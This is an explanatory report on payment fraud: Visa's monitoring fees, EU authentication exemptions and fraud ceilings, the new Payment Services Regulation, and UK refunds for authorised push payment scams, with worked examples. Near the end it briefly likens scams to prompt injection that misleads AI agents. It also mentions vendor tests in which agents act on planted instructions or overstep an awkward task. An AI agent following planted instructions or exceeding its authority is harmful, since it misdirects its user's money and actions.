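D is the total delay in receiving labels, and N measures the size of the set of rules. γ is the share of labels that issuers never report, and δ is the share of payments declined. ε is the rate at which frauds get an honest label plus the rate at which honest payments get a fraud label. The unavoidable loss rises with delay and as fewer usable labels remain, and the effects of these defects multiply.

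For example, if γ is 20 percent, δ is 10 percent and ε is 20 percent, the denominator is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.46. For the same delay, the minimum regret is then about 47 percent higher than with complete and accurate labels. Halving the unreported share would lower the minimum regret by almost 6 percent. Correcting every false label would lower it by 20 percent, because that term is squared.

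The proof assumes that the loss on any one payment has an upper limit, that labels are better than chance, and that an adversary can choose the payments and losses to be as difficult as possible. Thieves do look for weak spots, and Dhama shows that they can do the most damage where labels are slowest to arrive, such as in cross-border payments with long disputes. But honest shoppers make most purchases and aren't trying to deceive the system, so the worst case may be far from the usual one. The paper contains no payment data to test this.

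Dhama also concludes that cleaner reporting may reduce losses more than better models would. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Regret measures only the distance from the best rule in the set, not how good that rule is, so a better set of rules could cut fraud even if regret stayed the same. The bound also doesn't prove that fraud must persist. If the average delay stays constant, minimum regret grows only with the square root of the number of payments, so minimum regret per payment shrinks toward zero. Fraud persists partly because thieves change their methods, which makes old labels less useful.

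### Honest customers turned away

Even a good model produces many false declines, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, roughly the rate on American debit cards. A model that stops 700 of the frauds and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of the honest payments will refuse 4,995 honest payments, about seven for every fraud it stops. A company could report its false-decline rate as 0.5 percent, the share of honest payments it refused, or as 88 percent, the share of refusals that were mistakes.

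These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. A shop can count its refusals but can't see which were mistakes, for the same reason that a model can't learn from them. It could estimate how many were by accepting a random sample of the orders it would normally refuse and waiting for disputes. If 60 in 100 of those orders brought no dispute, around 60 percent of its refusals were probably mistakes. Dhama recommends this kind of experiment, although the shop has to pay for the frauds it lets through.

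The public evidence is weaker than that. Raise's results include no count of false declines. In *VAMP*, a post for the Merchant Risk Council trade association, Briscoe (2025) warned that Visa's new limits could make merchants' fraud rules too aggressive. Shoppers would then move the refused card to the "back of wallet" and call their banks more often. Briscoe did not estimate how many shoppers this would affect.

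Each refusal can still cost a substantial amount. If refusing an honest customer also loses $30 of profit on later orders, the shop with a 30 percent margin should accept a $100 order with a fraud risk of up to 41 percent, instead of 26 percent.

### How Visa's program works

Merchants do not set their tolerance for fraud entirely alone. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, or VAMP, measures each merchant and each acquirer every month. Visa (2025) defines the ratio in a fact sheet as

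(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions.

The ratio covers only card-not-present payments and counts items, so a $5 fraud weighs as much as a $5,000 one. The fraud reports come from issuers. The disputes include complaints unrelated to theft, such as non-delivery. If the issuer both reports and disputes the sneakers purchase, that one fraud counts twice, according to Stripe's guide. A merchant with no other disputes could therefore reach a ratio of 1.5 percent when only 0.75 percent of its payments are fraudulent.

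The current limits for the United States, Canada, the European Union and Asia Pacific are below. They apply only to merchants with at least 1,500 counted items a month.

| Whose ratio | Limit | Fee per counted item |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5 percent | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7 percent | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5 percent | $8 |

*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists the fees. It also says that Visa allows a grace period for a first breach within 12 months. In Europe and Asia Pacific, Visa waives the fee on some fraud chargebacks that already incur another Visa fee.

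Visa used to run separate programs for disputes and fraud. Keith Briscoe recalls in the podcast *The Evolution of VAMP and Card Network Fraud Monitoring* (Uriarte, 2026) that a merchant entered the dispute program at 100 disputes a month and 0.9 percent of transactions. The fraud program began at $75,000 of fraud and the same percentage. Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022) lists a penalty of $50 per dispute, starting in a merchant's fifth month over the standard limit.

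The combined program replaced the earlier programs on April 1, 2025. Its first version counted fraud reports and non-fraud disputes, with acquirer limits of 0.3 and 0.5 percent. In May 2025, Visa announced that the formula would include every dispute (Fabara, 2025, *New security program refresh takes aim at payments fraud*). Visa raised the acquirer limits to their present levels to compensate. It also lowered the fees, which Merchant Risk Council's *Understanding Visa's VAMP Program* (2025) had listed as $5 and $10.

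Visa began charging for excessive ratios in October 2025 and for acquirers above the lower limit in January 2026. On April 1, 2026, it cut the merchant limit from 2.2 to 1.5 percent. Stripe reports that in October 2026 Visa added another program in Asia Pacific to catch risky merchants soon after they open, before they process enough payments to fall under VAMP. Visa doesn't publish that program's thresholds.

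### What the ceiling does to a merchant's sums

A hypothetical software company with a 90 percent margin sells 100,000 licenses a month at $100 each, all to Visa cardholders, and has 400 frauds. If the issuer reports and disputes every fraud, each counts twice, so the company has 800 counted items and a ratio of 0.8 percent. It can now accept 1,000 more orders, each with a 60 percent risk of fraud. With a $15 dispute fee, the 400 honest orders earn $36,000 and the 600 fraudulent ones cost $15,000, so the company gains $21,000 and should accept them all.

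The extra orders raise its counted items to 2,000 and its ratio to almost 2 percent, above Visa's limit. Forter's *Visa's Updated VAMP Program*, a blog post from a fraud-prevention vendor, notes that the fee then applies to every counted item in the month, including those below the limit. Once any grace period is over, the company owes 2,000 × $8 = $16,000, which takes all but $5,000 of the gain. If it stays over the limit, it may also lose its ability to accept cards, a risk few companies would take for $5,000.

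Before the fee, the company had little reason to care about the trouble those 600 frauds caused cardholders and their banks. Visa's ceiling charges it for some of that trouble, but crudely. On 100,000 payments, the 1,500th counted item raises the bill from zero to $12,000, while a merchant safely below the limit pays nothing for one more fraud. The limit also doesn't vary with margins, so it is the same for a software company as for an electronics store. The 2015 liability shift for chip cards, by contrast, let each shop compare the cost of a terminal with its own losses.

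Visa's limits on acquirers also affect merchants. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) warns that if an acquirer exceeds its limit, its merchants with ratios of at least 0.5 percent pay the fees. Suppose a shop has 50,000 payments and 300 counted items in a month, a ratio of 0.6 percent. That is well within the shop's own limit, but if its acquirer is in Visa's "above standard" tier, the shop can owe $4 per counted item, or $1,200 for the month. An acquirer can lower its overall ratio by making risky merchants improve or by dropping them, so even merchants too small to reach the 1,500-item minimum have a reason to watch their ratio.

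Berryman (2026), in *The fraud report is a third ledger*, explains that when a shop uses an approved identity check, the issuer may have to bear the fraud loss and lose the right to dispute it. The issuer must still report the fraud, and the report counts against the shop even if the issuer bore the loss.

Visa says the program is working. Fabara (2026), in *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security*, reports that the ratio for the acquirers Visa had identified fell by 45 percent in one quarter, and that acquirers which improved also had higher approval rates. The higher approval rates are some evidence against the fear of more false declines. But the figures come from Visa, which runs the program, and there was no control group. Visa picked out acquirers with unusually bad ratios, and some of them would have improved anyway. Fabara also credits tools that settle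 complaints before they become formal disputes, and a move away from high-risk business. The tools lower the ratio without necessarily stopping any theft, and dropping risky merchants raises an acquirer's approval rate even if nothing changes for the remaining customers.

### Disputes that aren't fraud

Merchants' main objection is that the ratio includes reports of fraud that never happened. On Uriarte's podcast, Allan Shearer of J.P. Morgan recalled an early lesson that "not all disputes are fraud, and not all frauds are disputes." A customer who forgets a subscription and tells the bank that a stranger used the card can add both a fraud report and a dispute to the merchant's count. According to Briscoe's post, many issuers try to withdraw a report once they learn that no fraud occurred, but the correction doesn't always reach Visa's calculation.

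Stripe explains that monitoring programs also count disputes the merchant wins, partly because waiting for outcomes could take months. Merchants can get some fraud reports excluded through a Visa procedure called Compelling Evidence 3.0, but Briscoe reports that connecting to it can be expensive.

The merchants' position is complicated because Briscoe's members themselves asked Visa to add fraud disputes to the formula. They had been paying for tools that settle complaints early, but under the first version, settling a fraud complaint did not lower their ratio. If Visa counted fraud disputes and raised the limits to match, the members would be rewarded for preventing some of those disputes.

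Visa justifies counting everything by arguing that a dispute is a bad experience for the customer whoever is at fault. Fabara's 2025 announcement says the wider formula should push merchants to review their products and marketing as well as their fraud checks. That is reasonable for disputes caused by confusion, which merchants can often prevent by using a recognizable name on card statements and making subscriptions easy to cancel. It is less reasonable when customers knowingly dispute their own purchases, because merchants can do little except refuse similar orders, and some of the people they refuse will be honest.

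## Europe's fraud-rate ceilings and customer authentication

Visa charges merchants once their fraud and disputes pass a limit. European law instead requires an extra identity check on most electronic payments, but lets banks and payment processors skip the check on low-risk payments if they keep their fraud rates below published ceilings.

### The check and the 3-D Secure protocol

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication, which means customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the check must also produce a code that works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for an €80 purchase can't use it for an €800 one. The rules took effect in September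 2019, but regulators gave the card industry until the end of 2020 to apply them to online shopping.

Online card payments usually go through 3-D Secure, a protocol that connects the shop, the card network and the card's issuer. When the buyer clicks "pay," the shop's software sends the issuer the amount, the delivery address and details of the buyer's device. The issuer computes a fraud score from these and its own records. If the risk looks low, it confirms the payment without the buyer noticing. Otherwise it sends a challenge, typically asking the buyer to open the bank's app and approve the purchase with a fingerprint. An extra check required only when a payment looks risky or is large is called step-up authentication.

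A silent pass doesn't meet the legal standard for strong authentication, so the issuer needs an exemption to use it. The shop's acquirer can also claim an exemption and send the payment for approval without using 3-D Secure. The issuer can still refuse and ask for a challenge.

### A published tolerable rate

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the exemptions. The transaction risk analysis exemption lets a provider (a bank or payment processor) skip the check on a remote payment that its software rates as low-risk. The largest payment the provider can exempt depends on its fraud rate.

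| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, bank transfers | Expected fraud on the largest payment at the card ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13 percent | 0.015 percent | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06 percent | 0.01 percent | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01 percent | 0.005 percent | 5 cents |

Payments above €500 can't use this exemption. Smaller payments lose it if the provider's software detects malware, an unusual device or location, or spending that is unusual for the customer.

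The tolerable fraud rate falls as the payment gets larger. The expected loss is almost the same in the first two rows, because the payment in the second is 2.5 times as large and the ceiling is a little under half as high. The last row is much stricter, which makes sense if losing €500 does more than five times the harm of losing €100, or if thieves concentrate on the largest payments that can avoid a check.

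Article 19 of the regulation defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorized or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the money is recovered. If an acquirer handles €200 million of online card payments in 90 days and €140,000 of them are fraudulent, its rate is 0.07 percent. It can exempt payments up to €100 from strong customer authentication, but not up to €250, even if it recovers half the money. Visa's ratio uses the number of items rather than their value, and includes disputes unrelated to fraud.

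The denominator includes payments that went through the check. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed this in reply to a questioner who feared that few providers would then qualify to exempt larger payments. That fear looks reasonable, because the average fraud rate on remote card payments in the European Economic Area (EEA) was 0.091 percent in 2024, low enough for the €100 band only. But including checked payments gives providers a useful incentive to check their riskiest payments, since doing so lowers their overall fraud rate and lets them exempt more of the others.

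Article 20 of *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* requires a provider that exceeds a ceiling to tell its national regulator immediately how it plans to bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in that band. It can start again after one quarter at or below the ceiling. The acquirer with a rate of 0.07 percent would lose the exemption in the €250 band but keep it in the €100 band. This is a gentler penalty than Visa's fee on every counted item.

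### Who pays when nobody checks

If the issuer doesn't require strong authentication, PSD2 protects the cardholder from any loss unless the cardholder committed the fraud. The provider that skipped the check bears the loss instead.

| What happened to the fraudulent payment | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The issuer sent a challenge and the thief passed it | Issuer |
| The issuer let the payment through silently | Issuer |
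| The acquirer claimed an exemption and the issuer approved the payment | Acquirer, which usually passes the loss to the shop |

The EBA has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a fraud rate under the ceiling. An acquirer with a low fraud rate can therefore exempt a payment even if the issuer's rate is high.

The cardholder's protection is weaker after an authentication challenge. PSD2 caps their share of the loss at €50 if a thief misuses the card, but the cap does not apply if the cardholder was grossly negligent, for instance by reading out a security code to a stranger. Countries differ on what counts as gross negligence.

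### When a challenge is worth sending

A challenge pays when the fraud it stops is worth more than the honest sales it loses plus the cost of the check itself. Let p be the probability that an order is fraudulent, L the loss from a fraud and G the profit from an honest sale. The challenge stops a share s of frauds, drives away a share a of honest buyers and costs k to run. The shop should send it when

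psL > (1 − p)aG + k.

Collecting the terms in p gives p > (aG + k)/(sL + aG).

A merchant with a 30 percent margin earns €60 on an honest €200 order. If the order is fraudulent, the merchant loses €140 of goods and pays a €15 dispute fee, for a total of €155. If a challenge stops 90 percent of frauds, loses 8 percent of honest buyers and costs 10 cents, it is worthwhile when the fraud risk exceeds (4.80 + 0.10)/(139.50 + 4.80), or 3.4 percent. At a 1 percent risk, the challenge would prevent €1.40 of fraud on average and cost €4.85. At a 5 percent risk, it would prevent €6.98 and cost €4.66.

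Suppose the shop receives 10,000 such orders. Its fraud score flags 200 of them as risky, and 15 of those are fraudulent. Another 5 frauds are among the 9,800 orders that were not flagged. The table includes all fraud losses, regardless of who bears them.

| Policy | Fraud losses | Profit lost on abandoned orders | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge nobody | €3,100 | €0 | €0 | €3,100 |
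| Challenge the 200 risky orders | €1,008 | €888 | €20 | €1,916 |
| Challenge everybody | €310 | €47,904 | €1,000 | €49,214 |

Asking every customer to authenticate is by far the most burdensome policy, because almost all the people it interrupts are honest. Having an AI agent stop to ask for its user's approval involves a similar trade-off.

The same formula gives the issuer a threshold of about 0.08 percent, roughly a fortieth of the shop's. European law caps the interchange fee on consumer credit cards at 0.3 percent, so the issuer earns at most 60 cents on the €200 order, but it loses €200 if it lets a fraud through without a challenge. A real issuer would set the threshold higher, since an annoyed customer may switch to another bank's card, but it would still want many more challenges than the shop does. The liability rule gives the two sides a way to settle this. A shop that wants fewer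 challenges can ask its acquirer to claim the exemption, and the shop then bears the fraud losses.

The ceiling can make that trade-off unworkable. If the shop challenges only its risky orders, about 6.5 frauds remain among some 9,970 completed purchases, a rate of 0.065 percent. A €200 order falls in the €250 band, where the limit is 0.06 percent. An acquirer whose shops all looked like this one would lose the exemption for that band, and buyers would face many more challenges unless issuers used exemptions of their own. The shops could get under the ceiling if each refused 75 of its 200 risky orders, but each would give up about €3,800 of profit to avoid less than €90 of fraud. These figures leave out the trouble fraud causes cardholders and any thieves whom stricter rules would deter.

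### How many buyers give up

The threshold depends heavily on the share of honest buyers who abandon the purchase when challenged, and the 8 percent used here is an invented figure. If only 2 percent gave up, the shop should challenge any purchase with a risk above 0.9 percent. If 15 percent did, it should challenge only those with a risk above 6.1 percent.

There is little good public evidence on how many sales these checks lose. The closest figures come from the *Global Payments Report 2026* by Ravelin, which sells fraud-prevention software. In North America, 85 percent of 3-D Secure challenges succeeded between January and July 2025, up from 84 percent a year earlier. The failures include thieves being stopped, buyers mistyping a code, and people giving up. Some honest buyers presumably tried again or used another card. So 15 percent probably overestimates those shops' lost sales, and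 it may not apply in Europe, where buyers meet these checks more often.

The overall success rate, which includes silent passes, rose from 61 to 85 percent over the same period. Such a large rise in one year suggests that friction depends heavily on how shops and banks set up the system, so a shop shouldn't treat its abandonment rate as fixed. To measure it properly, a shop could challenge a random sample of low-risk orders and count how many of those buyers still completed a purchase within, say, a week.

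### Fraud with and without the check

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, contains the latest EU-wide data. Payment fraud in the EEA reached €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17 percent from 2023. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of it, or 3.3 basis points of card spending. The rate was 0.7 basis points for in-person card payments and 9.1 for remote ones.

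Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the fraud rate without it was three times as high by value. The EBA and ECB conclude that the requirement has reduced fraud.

They may well be right, but providers exempt the payments that look safest, which makes authentication seem less effective than it is. Among bank transfers, authenticated payments even had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to exempt transfers including safe ones, such as payments between a customer's own accounts.

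Other differences make authentication look more effective than it is. Unauthenticated card payments include subscription charges and other payments that the shop initiates, which have their own fraud problems. Thieves also look for payments that won't be authenticated, as the EBA (2025) warned when it released the figures. Fraud is 17 times as high on cross-border payments outside the EEA as on domestic ones, but the two differ in more than authentication, so the law doesn't account for the whole gap.

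The French figures below, in basis points, cover some of these groups separately. They come from the *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (2026) of the OSMP, France's payment security observatory, which is chaired by a deputy governor of the central bank.

| French card payments online | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| Strongly authenticated | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Exempt, sent through 3-D Secure | 5.4 | 5.2 |
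| Exempt, sent outside 3-D Secure | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| Started by the merchant, such as subscriptions | 31.4 | 22.2 |

Payments that issuers approved through 3-D Secure without a full check had less fraud than payments that passed one. The simplest explanation is that issuers have plenty of data about the buyer and the device, so they are good at picking out safe payments. Exempt payments sent outside 3-D Secure had almost six times as much fraud, perhaps because issuers see less information about them. If so, the data a shop shares matter a good deal even when there is no full check.

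The overall French fraud rate is at its lowest ever, according to the OSMP (2026), but it has only just dropped below 13 basis points, the loosest of the EU's ceilings. Individual providers can still have rates much lower than the national average.

The check can confirm that the real customer approved a payment, but not that the customer understood what they were approving. None of the comparisons above captures this larger gap. In 2024, 74 percent of bank transfer fraud by value involved tricking the payer into sending the money, up from 65 percent in 2023. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on transfers, against 38 percent on cards. The EBA and ECB suspect that some providers treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorized, which leaves the customer to bear the loss.

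### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, would move some of those losses back to banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026), the regulation and a companion directive will replace PSD2. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026.

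The regulation isn't law yet. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after it enters into force, or in late 2028 if that happens early in 2027.

The main new right covers bank impersonation. Suppose a caller whose number appears as the bank's persuades a customer to transfer €5,000, and the customer approves the payment with a fingerprint. Today the bank may well say that the customer authorized it. Under Article 59, the bank would have to refund the full €5,000 if the customer is a consumer, notifies the bank promptly, and reports the fraud to the police. The bank could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, and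 it would have to prove them.

The new rules would give victims of impersonation fraud weaker protection than customers already have when a thief makes the payment. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026), an October press release, describes a Polish bank customer who entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. The court ruled that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, and could then try to recover the money from her. In an impersonation case under the new rules, the bank would have 15 business days to decide and could refuse without refunding the customer first.

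The regulation would also make a passed challenge less useful to banks as a defense. Berryman (2026), in *The monitoring you have to prove*, reads Article 83 as requiring an issuer to show the customer that its fraud monitoring ran on the payment, and to refund the money if it can't. An issuer would then need records of what it assessed and when, as well as proof that the customer answered the challenge. The rules are still written for payments made by a person, so they fit purchases by AI agents badly.

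The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that online platforms will in some cases have to reimburse banks that have refunded customers for fraud that started on the platform. Phone and internet companies would have to take measures against faked numbers and email addresses. Banks would have to check on every transfer that the payee's name matches the account number, and refund the customer if they got the check wrong.

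Customers could set their own spending limits too. If someone raised a limit by phone or app, the higher limit would take effect after four hours by default, so a scammer who talked a customer into raising it couldn't empty the account at once. Honest customers would face a short, predictable wait, but the delay would cap losses that the bank can't reliably detect.

The impersonation refund applies only when the scammer poses as the customer's own bank. Someone who sends money to a fake police officer, investment adviser or relative would still have authorized the payment under the general rules, and would usually bear the loss.

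## British refunds for people tricked into paying

In Britain, someone who sends money to a fake police officer or investment adviser can usually get most of it back. This kind of theft is called authorized push payment (APP) fraud. The thief lies about who will receive the money or what it is for, and the customer "pushes" it from their own account to the thief's.

Suppose a caller posing as a detective tells a woman that staff at her bank are stealing from her, and that she must move £5,000 to a "safe" account. Identity checks can't stop the transfer, because she is the real customer and wants to make it. Prompt injection similarly misleads an agent that has the authority to act.

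UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade association, puts losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, across about 248,000 cases. In 71 percent of cases the victim paid for goods or services that never arrived, losing £671 on average. Investment scams made up only 6 percent of cases but 38 percent of losses, averaging almost £15,000 per case.

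### The refund rules

Refunds became mandatory on October 7, 2024. Until then, most large banks followed a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review that the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, reports that banks that followed the code refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms outside it refunded 17 percent, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

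PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the new rules, which apply to other payment firms as well as banks.

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and charities |
| Which payments | Transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the everyday instant system, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
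| Who pays | The sending bank refunds the customer and can recover half from the receiving bank |
| Excess | The sending bank may hold back up to £100 |
| Time limits | Customers have 13 months to claim. Banks have five business days to pay, or up to 35 if they need more information |
| Exceptions | The customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent |

If the woman's bank applies the full excess, she gets £4,900 back and each bank pays £2,450. If her bank waives the excess, she gets the full £5,000, but the receiving bank still owes only £2,450.

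The receiving bank pays because it provides the account that the thief uses. This is often a mule account, whose holder receives stolen money and passes it on. Before October 2024, receiving banks generally paid nothing toward refunds, so they had little financial reason to look for such accounts.

Gross negligence means "a significant degree of carelessness," which is more serious than ordinary negligence. A customer might be grossly negligent if they ignored a specific warning that a payment was probably a scam, or failed to report the fraud promptly. The bank has to prove gross negligence. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose circumstances made them vulnerable to the scam.

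The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad, ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, or money that victims move to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then send to a thief. The rules were written with human victims in mind, and *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, points out that they don't make clear whether a deceived AI agent counts as a victim.

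American law offers much less to someone tricked into paying through Zelle, an instant-payment network owned by large US banks. Regulation E, which limits losses on stolen debit cards, also covers Zelle transfers that a thief makes from someone else's account. It generally doesn't cover transfers that customers are tricked into making themselves. In 2023 Zelle began requiring banks to refund victims of some impostor scams, but that is the network's own rule, and it covers far fewer cases than the British one.

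### Losses before and after

UK Finance's figures cover all APP fraud, including payments abroad and payments by larger businesses.

| Year | Losses | Cases | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7 million | 154,614 | 42 percent |
| 2021 | £583.2 million | 195,996 | 44 percent |
| 2022 | £485.2 million | 207,372 | 59 percent |
| 2023 | £459.7 million | 232,427 | 62 percent |
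| 2024 | £484.0 million | 231,474 | 56 percent |
| 2025 | £576.4 million | 248,070 | 61 percent |

Frontier Economics found that scams fell under the scheme, even though the figures above show losses rising by 19 percent in its first full year. In the year after October 2024, the value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

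UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier dates it by when the victim sent the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the scheme began.

Investment scams account for nearly all of the rise in UK Finance's figures since 2023. Without them, losses were still flat rather than down by a fifth, at about £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Part of the remaining gap comes from payments abroad, where Frontier estimates that personal customers' losses rose from £21 million to £60 million.

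To make a consistent comparison with its 2023 baseline, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. These made up about 80 percent of the value in the baseline. Because the comparison leaves out scams reported later, Frontier can't yet tell whether investment scams, the costliest type, have fallen.

Losses fell from 1.8 to 1.2 basis points of all money sent over Faster Payments. That is far below the 17.6 basis points for American debit cards, but the average loss per victim is much larger, at about £2,300 per British case in 2025 against $78 per fraudulent debit purchase.

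Frontier estimates that banks refunded 65 percent of victims' losses under the scheme, up from 54 percent before it. The PSR (2026) puts the figure at 88 percent, or £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026. Its figure is higher because, unlike Frontier's, it leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible, such as those for money lost through a crypto exchange. Frontier also found that refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent across firms, though some of that range reflects inconsistent record-keeping.

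### How much the scheme contributed

Losses were falling before refunds became mandatory, dropping by 21 percent between 2021 and 2023 under the voluntary code. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that losses in the first half of 2024, still before the scheme started, were 18 percent lower than a year earlier. Banks may have been preparing for the scheme by then, since the PSR had published the final rules in December 2023. Because the scheme applied to every firm at once, Frontier had no comparison group and could not separate the scheme's effect from other causes.

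The best evidence that the scheme helped is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 percent at most, and some made no progress. The scheme could explain this difference, because the firms with the worst rates had the most to lose from the new liability. But unusually bad rates might have drifted back toward the average without it, or firms with weak controls might have been catching up anyway.

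Interviews support the first explanation. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds was "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. It built new detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. A firm that already refunded its own customers said that without the scheme it would not have made major changes to its checks for mule accounts at that time. The scheme probably reduced fraud, but its effect could be smaller than the 21 percent fall, or larger if scams would otherwise have grown.

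Some thieves may have switched to other payment routes. Besides the rise in payments abroad, scam payments to crypto exchanges grew from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although that growth began well before the scheme.

Whether the scheme is worth its cost depends heavily on how much fraud it has displaced to payments abroad. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims haven't reported yet, and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in payments abroad, changes the result to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the scheme's benefits exceed its costs, because it expects fraud would have grown without the scheme.

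### Do refunds make people careless?

The main objection to the scheme is moral hazard. Suppose a buyer is about to send £1,000 to an unfamiliar seller, with a 2 percent chance that the seller is a thief. Checking the seller would take £3 worth of the buyer's time and halve the risk. Without refunds, the check saves the buyer £10 on average, so it is worth doing. If the bank refunds everything above £100, the check saves the buyer only £1, and a purely selfish buyer wouldn't bother.

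The usual reply is that refunds shift the incentive to prevent fraud from customers to banks. The two banks now expect to pay £18 on that transfer, or £9 each. If the sending bank can halve the risk by holding the payment and asking questions, it saves £4.50 on average, so the check is worth making if it costs £4. The receiving bank has the same reason to find and close the thief's account.

However, the equal split weakens each bank's incentive, just as bearing only half the losses weakens a merchant's. The sending bank wouldn't pay £6 for that check, because the check would save it only £5 of the £10 total. Making the sending bank pay everything would solve that problem but leave the receiving bank with no reason to act.

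The PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Since the scheme began, banks have rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer took too little care, and in early 2026 the figure was 2 percent. This is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that it is hard to reject a claim on this ground even when they think the customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground while others never did, which suggests that the rate depends as much on the bank as on the customer. A better test would be whether more customers ignore scam warnings now than before October 2024.

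There are other reasons to doubt that carelessness has increased much so far. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the scheme, and the rest couldn't have become less careful because of it. Being deceived also does harm that a refund doesn't repair, and 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects. But awareness will probably grow, so the first year was not a full test of the moral-hazard argument.

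Refunds could also tempt people to invent scams. Banks rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value for this reason, though a few banks suspect more cases than they can prove.

### What payment data can't reveal

Banks can act on their new incentive only if they can tell which payments are scams. *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, May 2026), a theoretical paper, proves that payment data cannot help banks tell scams from genuine payments when the two look alike.

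Let π be the share of payments that are scams, and let x be everything the bank's model sees about a payment, such as its amount and time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the payment is a scam is

π·p(x | scam) / [π·p(x | scam) + (1 − π)·p(x | genuine)].

If x is equally common among scams and genuine payments, p(x | scam) and p(x | genuine) are equal and cancel out, leaving just π. If π is also the same for every kind of payment, the model has to give them all the same score. Given one scam and one genuine payment, it would pick out the scam half the time, and more data or a better algorithm wouldn't help.

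The proof is simple, and its assumption is an extreme case. Dhama acknowledges that real scams differ a little from ordinary payments. They may involve round amounts, for example, or go to newly opened accounts. The practical lesson is that banks should look for information outside the payment itself:

- whether the customer is on the phone while paying, and for how long
- whether someone else is viewing or controlling the customer's screen
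- whether the customer hesitates or seems to be following instructions
- whether the receiving account is new, or has been taking money from many first-time senders

Dhama suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that a model with all these signals might rank a scam above a genuine payment about 88 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a model with only payment data.

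As with card fraud, even a strong signal produces many false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and that customers are on the phone during 40 percent of scam payments but only 2 percent of genuine ones. Then only about one in 500 payments made during a call is a scam. A short warning or a delay would be easier to justify than blocking every such payment, and combining several signals could reduce the number of genuine payments flagged.

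No single firm has all of this information. The sending bank can see how the customer behaves in its app, while the receiving bank knows the history of the thief's account. Firms told Frontier that sharing data in real time remains difficult and that efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

Online platforms and phone companies may be able to spot a scam before either bank, but they pay nothing toward refunds under the scheme. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of cases in 2025 began online and 17 percent began with a call or text. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms thieves use to find victims. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) also schedules a formal consultation on the refund policy for December.

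## Measured failure rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents

British banks can calculate the share of the money their customers send that goes to scammers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead publish the share of tests in which their agents did something they shouldn't have. In some tests, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find, while in others the agent has to complete an awkward task without overstepping, with no attacker involved.

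### Difficult office tasks

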